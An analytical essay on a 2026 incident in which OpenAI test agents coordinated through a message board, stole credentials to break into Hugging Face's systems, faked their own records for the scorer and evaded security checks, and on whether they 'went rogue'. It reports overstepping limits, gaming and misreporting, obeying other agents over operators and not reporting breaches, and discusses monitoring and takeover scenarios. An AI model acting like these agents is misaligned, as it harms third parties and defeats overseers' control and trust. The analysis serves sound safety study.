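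Research supports part of his point. Shenzhi Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, as one of Alibaba's Qwen models worked through competition mathematics problems. At more than half of the positions, the model had practically only one option. In the most uncertain fifth, entropy was at least about 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. The researchers called these tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning could branch there.

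They then applied RLVR to only that fifth of the tokens. In a smaller model, this worked about as well as training on all the tokens, and in larger models it worked better. Training on only the other four-fifths worked much worse. So Salvaggio is right that a small number of open choices matter a lot in this kind of training. But the typical forking tokens included "thus" and "since" as well as "wait" and "suppose", so a word can mark a fork without sounding tentative. The study also covered mathematics and used different models, so it can't show which words mattered in OpenAI's training.

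### Does longer writing bring more success?

Salvaggio says, "The longer a model writes, the more likely it reaches the verifiable reward." This is true in some comparisons but not in others. As R1-Zero trained, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Hard problems often need more steps, and a model with room for them can try several approaches and check them.

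But when a model answers the same question many times, its longer attempts are often the worse ones. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Overthink it* that the shortest attempts were up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. A model that hasn't found the answer keeps writing. Training can also lengthen answers for reasons unrelated to success. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that one popular formula spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token in a short one.

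OpenAI found a link between longer reasoning and use of the message board, but this is not evidence that longer reasoning solved more tasks. On an impossible task, longer reasoning can't produce an honest solution, but it does give the agent more chances to think of a dishonest one. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a forbidden route in each hour of work. The chance that it has found one is about 10% after 10 hours and about 87% after 200 hours.

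### Where "perhaps answer online" came from

An agent wrote "perhaps answer online?" only for itself, in its chain of thought. Wallace quoted that chain of thought on stage during OpenAI's Black Hat talk, according to Chaos Labs' write-up, *The swarm that wasn't supposed to exist* (2026). Salvaggio mistakes the line for the first note.

Chaos Labs links the line to the agent with the unreadable spreadsheet on 8 May. That may be wrong, because the line just before it reads "this strongly suggests no exploitation possible", which fits a hacking task better than work on a spreadsheet. The wording is approximate because Chaos Labs worked from an automatic transcript of the talk.

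The first real message between agents was the request of 12 May for a missing file. OpenAI published part of the thinking behind it: "Could communicate by uploading note 'anyone found softtrace?' but likely no." The agent left the note despite writing "likely no", which should not happen if words such as "perhaps" open paths and words such as "no" close them. Another line that Chaos Labs gives from the same episode would have been a better example for Salvaggio: "maybe another agent in different environment possesses the target".

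He is right that the idea of looking online came early. SC World's conference report *Black Hat 2026* (2026) says that stuck agents thought solutions might be on the internet, and that while trying to reach it, one discovered it could upload files. But there was probably no single first step. OpenAI's list of events includes a file that an agent wrote to the package service on 20 April, more than two weeks before the spreadsheet task.

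### What OpenAI's training rewarded

OpenAI itself produced the best evidence for Salvaggio's view of where the behaviour came from, though he makes little use of it. After the attack, OpenAI searched the chains of thought from millions of past runs for signs of misalignment. It found that cheating had risen over the training runs that led to the internal research model. Most of the cheating was simple, such as finding the answer on a public website or in an older version of some code.

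OpenAI also found a rise in what it calls "out-of-bounds infrastructure probing", where an agent explores or attacks the systems around its task. In one training task, an agent working on a test copy of a social media site had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the page had no setting for the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in later runs.

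OpenAI published what one agent wrote before copying a hidden program instead of recreating it: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." The reward depended on the result, so the agent got the same credit as if it had recreated the program.

In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. It was still so rare that OpenAI had to enlarge the scale of its chart to show it. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication spread from training in which agents earned rewards by working together through an official tool.

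The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July ran on a model that had been trained while the old board and the unintended internet access were still available. They had no memory of that training, but it had changed the model, which may be why wiping the board had so little effect.

Wallace, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was not very surprised. He said that training pressures models to work quickly, which pushes them towards shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, first wondered whether OpenAI meant a training run when it described the events of May, and decided that it did because the speakers mentioned a reward signal. A day later, he wrote that he increasingly suspected this was the key to what went wrong.

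These findings show that the behaviour rose during training and that OpenAI rewarded examples of it, but not how much the rewards contributed to the July attack. The charts cover a single training run, and the chart on probing covers only part of it. OpenAI says that rewarding the probing "may have contributed" to similar behaviour in its hacking tests, and that reinforcing the use of improvised channels "likely" made the message board a more obvious idea. A firmer answer would require training a second copy of the model without those rewards.

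Even so, the findings support Salvaggio's claim that nobody needs to imagine a machine rebelling. They give less support to his claim that the agents were only producing text, because OpenAI had rewarded its model for getting a result by any available means, and doing that is close to what people usually mean by pursuing a goal.

### The reasons the agents wrote down

For the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the AI readers that Wijk and colleagues used assigned these reasons:

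| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of past runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was meant to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four reasons. The AI readers also picked a main reason for each agent. For about 60% it was the scorer, and for about 30% it was solutions or past runs.

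The labels are largely unchecked, and some of the categories overlap. For example, an agent might want records of past runs either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had judged other agents. The counts therefore can't fully settle whether OpenAI was right to call the search for solutions a primary driver.

The agents' written reasons were mostly practical and related to the test, but many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's coordinators, thought old logs might contain "novel exploration" even if every earlier attempt had failed. It added that it had a large budget and could help the "broader ecosystem". This looks more like a search for anything useful than a plan.

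### Do written reasons match the real ones?

An agent's written reasons are useful evidence only if they are related to its actions. Researchers call this relationship the "faithfulness" of a chain of thought, and experiments have found that it varies widely.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written thoughts reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. The models learned to cheat more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

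If OpenAI's agents had been like this, the METR investigators would have learned very little from their thoughts. But they constantly wrote about cheating. They worked hard to fake the record of their actions but made no similar effort to hide their thoughts, which were in the same transcripts. One agent even asked itself whether its thoughts were logged and concluded that they were.

The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it can't carry out an attack that takes days that way. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was hard enough to need written reasoning. OpenAI researchers Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had reported a similar result with an earlier model in *Monitoring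 Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). Their AI monitor caught 95% of cheating when it could read the model's thoughts, and 60% when it saw only actions.

Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI says it tries to avoid such training, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be why the agents were so open in their written thoughts.

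The agents' written thoughts often fit what they did next. Agent 49903 wrote that its script for gathering information about the scorer would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20%, and then it deleted the script. These estimates weren't careful, since a few sentences earlier it had put the risk at more than 10%, but the deletion followed from them.

In other cases the agents' written thoughts were a poor guide to their actions. One agent wrote that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Written thoughts can also leave out the effects of training. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the METR sample gave helping others as a reason, but OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and this training could have influenced many of the other 79 without appearing in their thoughts.

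### Mere text, useful fictions and roles

Critics of AI have experimental support for treating written reasoning as mere text. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve mazes by writing out search steps before the answer. Other models, trained on steps from different mazes, did about as well and sometimes better, although the steps they wrote had nothing to do with the maze they were solving. So text can help a model reach an answer even if it doesn't mean what a reader thinks it means.

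The July agents' text was different because its content affected what they did. After reading the notes that PHASEONE10841 had left for it, PHASEONE[big] wrote that it didn't need to inspect a piece of source code because its predecessor already had. Notes about different code would not have saved it that work. Salvaggio's own statement that the language "is the reasoning" is more accurate here than the idea that it is only decoration.

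The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a system's goals without deciding what is going on inside it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he wrote that people can predict what something will do from physics, from knowledge of its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. He called the last method the intentional stance. Chess players use it against computers because they can't follow the program's calculations during a game but can assume that it will try to save its queen.

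It is hard to predict what the agents did without mentioning their mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts. On 9 July, an observer who knew how OpenAI really scored the runs, and assumed only that the agents would produce whatever earned a pass, would have expected them to submit the flags they already had. If the observer had instead assumed that the agents wanted to pass and thought the scorer would read their transcripts, the observer would have expected them to hold the flags back and fake a legitimate break-in. The agents put enormous effort into faking one. They even warned newcomers not to look at their own flags, because they thought that seeing one would count against them.

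The usual objection to the intentional stance is that it is too easy to adopt, since we can say that even a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm. Dennett accepted this, and thought there was no sharp line between a thermostat and a person. But someone who knows how a thermostat's switch works gains nothing by saying that it wants something. Nobody could have predicted the agents' behaviour by working through the model's billions of numbers, so describing their goals was more useful to an observer.

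Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has a different explanation, which fits the more theatrical parts of the record. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. In their example, a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model that says it has thought of an object may not have chosen one. If the user regenerates the model's last answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

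The agents wrote about "swarms", "sacrifice" and "permadeath", as hackers often do in fiction and on online forums. Once a few messages on the board had taken this tone, a model trained to continue text would tend to match it. The excitement in the transcripts may be mostly imitation, so it is weak evidence that any agent was excited.

Role-play is less helpful for explaining the attack itself, because an agent playing a hacker can break into a server only if its commands work. The agents also wrote down their plans and reread them, so, unlike the model in the guessing game, they had something to stick to. Shanahan and his co-authors pointed out that a model playing a character that wants to survive could do as much harm as a person who really wants to.

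### Can a text predictor have goals?

A mechanical account of what an agent did is compatible with an account of its goals, though Salvaggio treats the first as a replacement for the second. A chess program picks its moves by scoring the positions that possible moves lead to. It can also be true that it moved its bishop to protect its queen, which explains why it picked that move. Similarly, "next-token prediction" describes how an agent produced a command, while "it was looking for the scorer's code" explains why the command went to Hugging Face.

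His own word, "pathfinding", also implies a destination. When OpenAI closed one route through the package service, its agents found a new one within days. He compares the model to a pinball machine, but a pinball doesn't look for another way to the same spot when something blocks it.

The agents' goals were still much less stable than a person's, and often changed with whatever an agent had just read. One agent noted such a change: "Task originally exploit challenge; we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary." According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. The record is evidence that a particular agent intended to read a particular file, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had a lasting aim of its own, beyond the habits it picked up in training.

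Researchers could test how much the written thoughts controlled the agents by stopping a run, changing a sentence in the chain of thought, and seeing whether the agent's next action changed. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

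## Is an AI rogue if it breaks the rules while doing its task?

That depends on what "rogue" means, and people have used the word in at least four ways in this dispute. OpenAI's agents clearly went beyond what OpenAI had authorised, and for several days OpenAI did not control what they did. Nobody has published evidence that the agents were malicious or in revolt.

| Meaning of "rogue" | Does it fit the July attack? | Why |
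|---|---|---|
| Malicious or rebellious | No, on the published evidence | The agents wrote about the scorer, their tasks and helping one another, not about harming or defying anyone. |
| Acting beyond what its operators authorised | Yes | The instructions allowed one way into one program, and agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. |
| Outside its operators' control | Partly | For days OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing, but the models stayed on its computers and it could switch them off. |
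| Pursuing a goal its makers did not intend | Mostly yes | OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill. The agents wanted a passing score and were ready to fake the skill. |

Some of the disagreement is only about which meaning of "rogue" to use. Alan Woodward and Marius Hobbhahn gave Scientific American opposite answers on 22 July but hardly differed on the facts. Woodward denied that the agent had run amok. Hobbhahn called it rogue because a request to "just solve this task" had led to something OpenAI clearly did not intend, and he said he was not suggesting that the model had malicious goals.

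### "It was asked to do something, and it did it"

Woodward's only other point against the word was that the agent's way out was "to cheat, basically". Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, made the case more fully in Live Science on 25 July. He said people had relaxed some of the security controls, built a test that measured success by whether the model reached an objective, and underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected route. "The models didn't develop their own agenda," he said. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom quoted Buckley at length in *Going rogue* and disagreed with him.

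Two days after Buckley, Newport argued that getting around internet restrictions and breaking into servers are "exactly the kinds of things" that systems competing on ExploitGym are designed to do. He pointed out that the benchmark's developers had often seen agents get in through a weakness other than the one provided. He took this as a sign of how unpredictable language models are, and thought it nonsensical that a model with a fixed architecture could develop malicious intent.

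Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, gave a more general explanation in NYU's *What Went Wrong*. He said AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers explicitly train them not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to impose safety controls on their own. The university's headline still included "How an OpenAI Model Went Rogue", which is compatible with his explanation because explaining why a model broke the rules doesn't change the fact that it broke them.

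All four men commented before the reports of 26 August, while outsiders still knew little about the agents' instructions. Newport had described the specified weakness as a suggestion, but Wijk and colleagues then reported that the instructions required the agents to use it. Taken literally, Woodward's sentence is also wrong. OpenAI asked the agents to break into a particular program in a particular way. Many of them could not, and instead did something nobody had asked them to do.

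The best evidence that the agents weren't just following instructions is that they spent days trying to make it look as if they had obtained the flag in the permitted way. An agent that thought it was doing as it had been told would have had no reason to fake its record. Even Woodward's word "cheat" implies that there was a rule to break.

Buckley's version holds up better because it concerns how the test measured success. OpenAI's scoring was looser than its instructions, since any correct flag would have passed. But the agents believed otherwise, so the loose scoring can't explain their choices in July. Similar rewards in training may still have led the model to prioritize results over methods.

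In the argument about design, Newport confuses having a skill with having permission to use it. Companies hire hackers called penetration testers to look for weaknesses in their systems, and the contract lists the systems the testers may attack. A tester who broke into another company would be using the skills the client was paying for, but would still have gone far beyond the contract.

His point about alternative weaknesses is harder to answer. In the benchmark's May experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags (43%) by an unintended route, and headlines did not call it rogue. If ignoring the assigned weakness is enough to make an AI rogue, the word covers a lot of ordinary cheating on tests. Anyone who uses "rogue" to mean "unauthorised" therefore needs some threshold of seriousness. Using the wrong bug in a practice target is much less serious than hacking another company, which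 Hobbhahn put "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to complete the task. It's hard to think of a sensible threshold that hacking another company would not meet.

### "How misalignment was always going to work"

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, accepted much of the case against "rogue" but argued that it missed the point. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, written for Astral Codex Ten within days of OpenAI's admission on 21 July, he listed several mitigating facts, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails. He also granted that, in a sense, the AI had only done what it was told. "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" he wrote.

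His example was the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the entire world into paperclips, killing everyone. That AI also does what it was told. Haggstrom used the same example against Buckley, arguing that if "didn't go rogue" is true even of an AI that destroys the world in pursuit of its assigned goal, the phrase should no longer reassure anybody.

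This is a strong reply to anyone who infers that the agents were harmless because they had no agenda of their own, but it is a weaker argument for calling them "rogue". Someone could accept the whole argument and still reserve "rogue" for machines that rebel, and call the paperclip maximizer "catastrophically obedient" or "misaligned" instead.

Alexander also thought the attack confirmed a prediction in *AI 2027*, a forecast he co-wrote. It predicted that after teaching models to predict text, companies would train them to complete long tasks, and that this training would give them goals based on success. Such a model would "want" to finish the task in front of it, repeat whatever had worked in training, and become more capable in general. This was a reply to some critics, who had argued that language models don't have goals because they only predict text, so a model that imitates a helpful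 assistant will be helpful.

The August evidence supports much of this. OpenAI's training had rewarded some cheating, and most agents in the METR sample joined the attack partly to get shared infrastructure or credentials. According to the investigators' paraphrase, one agent reasoned that trying to get generic capabilities could help its peers.

But the phrase "for its peers" doesn't fit the theory so well. Alexander expected an AI that was too eager to succeed on its own test, but agents usually shared their discoveries even when this didn't help with their own task. Wijk and colleagues also did not notice any free-riding, such as agents steering the group towards their own problem.

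Some of these agents were doing what other agents told them to do. Wijk and colleagues think that agents may have taken requests on the message board as instructions. One researcher told Wijk's team that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. An agent under pressure to run a risky experiment wrote, "We should obey collective." OpenAI had never given the collective any authority, so obeying it was a serious failure to stay within bounds, though the word "obey" suggests that the agent did not see itself as rebelling.

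Alexander guessed that OpenAI's prompt did not tell the agents to leave other companies alone. Even if he was right about the wording, an instruction to use one weakness in one program already ruled out an attack on Hugging Face, so he conceded more than he needed to.

### What the agents knew

Alexander also asked whether the AI "knew" that it was doing wrong. In July his only evidence was a similar case at Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Anthropic was testing a tool at the time that translates a model's internal activity into words, and Alexander says the tool showed the model working out how to cover its tracks.

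The METR report answers his question more directly. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another asked itself whether a powerful step was ethical and within the scope of its task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged such limits, and they saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

They ran this check on only 10 to 30 transcripts. If no agent in a random sample of 30 thought the attack was allowed, the share of all attackers who thought so could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. With a sample of 10, it could be as high as about 26%. So some of the 700 attackers may have misunderstood their limits, but probably not most of them.

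Knowing the limits rarely stopped the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe one that worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and refused to take part. A second agent held a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key that way because of the "huge ethical risks", in the investigators' paraphrase, but it kept using stolen credentials to explore the company's systems. These cases count against Cappos's phrase "any available means", because the models had some limits, however weak.

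Other agents looked for permission on the message board. One that had gained credentials for a cloud computing service noted that nobody had posted a HOLD and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. The agent did check for rules, but it checked the wrong ones, since neither OpenAI nor the owner of the credentials had agreed to let other agents decide.

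Salvaggio quotes similar evidence in the Cybernetic Forests essay, where an agent notes that the attack is out of scope and adds "However task impossible, peers doing it". In the caption, Salvaggio explains that the agent recognised the task as impossible and "pivoted", but doesn't mention that it had first recognised it was about to exceed its scope.

Both sides can cite the line. Salvaggio can point out that the agent gives two reasons for continuing and that both resulted from OpenAI's choices. OpenAI ran the impossible tasks and gave the agents a shared service through which they could find their peers. The agent expresses no grievance or wish to be free. The word "However" even suggests that the agent gave the limit some weight and might have respected it if the task had been solvable.

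Alexander's side can point out that the agent stated the limit correctly and then crossed it. If an employee wrote "this is outside my authority, but the job is impossible and my colleagues are doing it", most people would say that the employee had knowingly broken the rules, though they might also blame the employer for setting the job. The agent's statement is therefore good evidence that it wasn't malicious, but also that it knew it was breaking the rules. To avoid the second conclusion, Salvaggio would have to argue that the statement isn't evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but then he couldn't use it to show that the impossible task led the agent to continue.

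### Nobody told a human

Between three and six agents considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating, but none of them did so or looked for a way to. One agent that had come across exposed credentials decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Another recognised evidence of a massive security breach at Hugging Face and wrote, "We can notify? No user." A third concluded that it had no way to report the problem externally. Some agents posted warnings on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs. The investigators took this account of the agents' reasons from one of their AI readers.

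There is little evidence that the agents conspired to stay silent. They often planned how to get past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check was blocking their next step, but they very rarely wrote about hiding from people. In one of the clearest exceptions, an agent considered keeping a method off the board, partly to avoid a "service patch". This may mean that it didn't want people to find and fix the weakness.

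A simpler explanation is that the agents were working without a user, had no obvious channel for reports and didn't see reporting as part of the job. OpenAI could have given them a channel and told them to use it. But the lack of a channel can't be the whole explanation, because the agents could probably have reached a human if they had been inclined to. They got onto the open internet, and one had access to email credentials and asked the board whether it could write to a stranger for a dataset.

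### Were the agents out of control?

Technology journalist Casey Newton wrote *A big week for AI denialism* for Platformer in the last week of July, after an argument on the social network Bluesky. Some users told him that the attack was a marketing stunt. Others said that there was nothing to worry about because software has no agency, or that the models were merely reproducing hacker stories from their training data. Newton compared these users to climate change deniers and said they were inviting everyone to stop thinking about AI. He disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

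His best argument was that AI companies are responsible for how their models behave and, at the same time, "frontier models are not fully under the control of their makers". This is a good answer to anyone who treats OpenAI's carelessness as proof that the models only did what people had programmed them to do. He also observed that a company under attack won't much care whether the attacker is sentient.

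Newton's evidence doesn't support a charge as harsh as "denialism." He was mostly answering social media users, who are easier to refute than Woodward or Buckley, and the facts were far from settled. Newton himself wrote that the models had broken in to steal the test answers, which the METR investigators later judged to be the less important motive. The charge doesn't fit Salvaggio well either, since he doesn't think the attack was a stunt or that there is nothing to worry about.

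Whether the agents were out of control depends partly on what their makers are supposed to control. Alexander cited the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that definition, the July agents were not rogue. In *On the Loose* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, used the word more broadly, calling the incident an early example of an AI that had "gone rogue" because the agents reached Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. But it also noted that the agents' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, never left OpenAI's computers.

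The agents reacted in different ways when people cut them off. When Hugging Face revoked their access on 13 July, some agents accepted it. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another told the board that a credential no longer worked. But that same day, agents regained administrator rights over OpenAI's package service, and by 19 July they controlled one of its clusters.

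Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) took the opposite view to Newton in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, writing that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". Their timeline gives some support for this. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were responsible, shut down the research models on 23 July, and stopped training and running them on 25 July. On 29 July it found one last version still active. Nothing in the timeline suggests that a model resisted being turned off, and OpenAI itself seems to have caused the delays.

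However, OpenAI did lose control of the agents, even though it might have prevented this with a better design and ended it as soon as it knew. It meant to isolate them, but they got around its repairs to the package service within two days.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave the most alarming assessment, as a personal view, in the week the report came out. She called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. She wrote that, compared with the publicly known cases of reward hacking from six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

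A few days later, after readers asked what she meant, she explained that she expected leading agents would probably be capable of a "rogue deployment" within six months, running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Such agents could disable the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they could gradually take control of it, and perhaps later of governments and armies that had come to depend on the same AI.

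Unlike Alexander and Newton, Cotra had worked with the transcripts, and the evidence had changed her mind. She had first believed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted the answer keys. She had also not expected the agents to put so much effort into faking their own records. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, but the same techniques altered the transcripts that the investigators were reading. She thought the agents had not tried very hard to be sneaky and could easily have been sneakier if they had cared about fooling people.

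This is a serious argument about what investigators might miss next time. The 50% figure is much weaker, because it describes an impression with no scale to measure it. Cotra's scenario also needs agents that pursue a hidden aim for months, across many runs and several generations of models. The July agents kept a project going for less than a week, to pass a test. Cotra did not claim that they had already set up a rogue deployment, and her warning could be right even if "rogue" is the wrong word for what happened in July.

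### Replies from Salvaggio's side

Salvaggio published his essay about a month after Alexander and Newton wrote, but he doesn't mention either of them or use the word "misalignment". He says that calling an AI "rogue" raises the question of whether "an intelligence is emerging". That is a fair objection to Patel's talk of civilizations, but Alexander's argument applies equally to a machine with no mind.

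His phrase "off leash" is closer to Alexander's position than either man's tone suggests, since a dog off its leash does things its owner doesn't want and failed to prevent. Alexander would add only that AI agents are getting more capable every few months.

Nguyen and colleagues reject the word "misaligned" along with "rogue". They argue that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". They prefer "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards that a company can be held responsible for. But people who talk about misalignment don't deny that humans build the models, and in the paperclip story a person gives the order. "Misaligned" means that the model's behaviour doesn't match what its makers wanted, and human decisions can be the entire cause of the mismatch.

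Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, went further and objected to the words "cheating" and "hacking". In his account, OpenAI failed to restrict the agents properly, and they followed a logical path to an outside server while coordinating "as they were instructed to do". The METR evidence contradicts his claim about coordination, because OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. It also undercuts his objection to the words, because the agents used stolen credentials to run commands on another company's servers. Salvaggio, whom Higgins quotes with approval, calls that hacking.

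Higgins also argues that OpenAI must either have permitted access to Hugging Face or have built inadequate guardrails. The guardrails were certainly inadequate, but that doesn't mean OpenAI permitted the access. His stronger point is that METR could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account of how well it had tried to contain the agents. That doesn't cast doubt on what the instructions said, however.

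Two other critics were more concerned with how the word "rogue" affects public debate than with whether it is accurate. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* on 29 July that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that headlines about rogue machines got the story wrong and distracted from the real problem. Because even an accurate word can be a distraction, the evidence about the agents' instructions doesn't answer this objection.

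### Should OpenAI have expected it?

The agents did not do what they were told, but OpenAI should still have expected something of this kind. People who say that the agents did follow instructions often also say that OpenAI should have expected the result. A shop that leaves its till open should expect to lose money, but it has not authorised the theft.

Newport cited a Financial Times report that describes more warning signs than OpenAI's own account. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had been using "increasingly aggressive training methods" to catch up with Anthropic, and had heard warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" after early tests showed that it lacked the right safeguards. Its staff were reportedly "unsurprised" by the attack. If the report is accurate, people had warned OpenAI about agents hacking their way out of a test as well as about misuse of the package service, but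 they did not necessarily foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

Several experts who spoke to Scientific American also thought that OpenAI had been careless, whatever they thought of the word "rogue". Woodward called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get as far as it did. Hobbhahn said a company building such an AI has to be able to contain it. OpenAI had announced new monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions and not just each step. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that the company hadn't had this before, and said it should be standard.

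Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, was more sympathetic. He said that companies had run tests like this for years and that the models had now become powerful enough for a failed test to spill into real systems. This only partly excuses OpenAI, because it was running the test to find out how powerful its models had become.

Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it an open secret in the industry that developers had long expected such an incident, and said that the best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". If she is right, Newport's explanation, "sloppiness", is incomplete, because a careful company might have had a similar accident. Anthropic's record partly supports her. Haggstrom reported around the start of August that the company had admitted to three cases in which its models got out of internal tests and hacked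 third parties, the earliest in April.

Toner and Newport may be talking about different kinds of prevention. Nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stays within its instructions when a task turns out to be impossible. Cutting a test off from the internet is a much older problem with known solutions, and Saxe thought OpenAI should probably have found a way to do it. The agents needed to install software for their tasks, so OpenAI would have had to choose the packages and load them in advance. That would have taken more work and might have made some tasks harder to run, but it would have worked whether or not the agents followed the rules.

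## Does calling the agents rogue shift blame away from OpenAI?

Calling the agents "rogue" has not brought OpenAI much leniency. A state attorney general used the word while demanding documents from the company, and a law professor used it while calling for tighter rules. The word may still affect how ordinary readers divide the blame, but the evidence from experiments on wording is mixed.

### Omission, excuse and advertisement

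Salvaggio's main complaint in the Cybernetic Forests essay is that the word "rogue" leaves out the people who built and ran the model, leaving only what he calls a "system from nowhere". He also thinks the word makes people afraid of the wrong thing, because it offers "fantasies of a machine getting smarter".

In a press note from the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls the idea that OpenAI's models have autonomy or intent "a convenient framing" for the company. She says it lets OpenAI "absolve themselves of any responsibility" and makes the models look "extremely powerful and unstoppable". She also says OpenAI had sidelined basic engineering that "could have perfectly prevented" the attack.

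These two benefits partly work against each other. If OpenAI persuades people that its models are unstoppable, it also gives them a reason to ask why it ran tens of thousands of agents on a network with a route to the internet. OpenAI could still get both benefits from different audiences, since the same story might impress a customer shopping for security software and lead a newspaper reader to think nobody could have prevented the hack. But the framing could be convenient for OpenAI without OpenAI having chosen it, and reporters supplied the word "rogue".

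Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), argues in an article published by the university that OpenAI reported the events as though the main actors were models that had "gone rogue", and that Patel's talk of civilisations followed from this. She is right that OpenAI presented the models as the main actors, since its August reports mostly describe what the agents did, but the phrase "gone rogue" was not OpenAI's.

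Dooms attributes the attack to how developers score their agents. A developer can have a second agent examine each step and estimate its effects, or can let the agent act and judge only the result. The first method takes more computing power and time, so developers combine the two. In her view, OpenAI's combination was inadequate, and its agents could improve their scores by doing undesirable things unnoticed. Her explanation fits what OpenAI found in its training runs better than it fits the July attack on Hugging Face, which didn't raise the agents' scores.

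She concludes that treating the models as human-like "shields" OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny and "even earns OpenAI admiration". The admiration is plausible, since people can be impressed by a break-in and still blame the company for it. But her claim about scrutiny is doubtful, because fifteen state attorneys general had already accused OpenAI of a complete lack of oversight by the time she wrote.

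### Responsibility gaps, crumple zones and agency laundering

Long before this attack, scholars had described several ways in which blame for a machine's behaviour can fall on the wrong person or on nobody. *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, describes one of them. Its premise is that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, meaning that they know how it will behave and can change that. A machine that learns may behave in ways its maker could not predict. It would then be unfair to blame the maker and pointless to blame the machine, so nobody would be responsible.

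In July, any such gap was small. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that the agents would attack it. But OpenAI's staff had learned in June that agents were using a message board to move through its network, and they could have stopped the tests. The word "rogue" is misleading if it makes readers think the whole attack was as unpredictable as its target.

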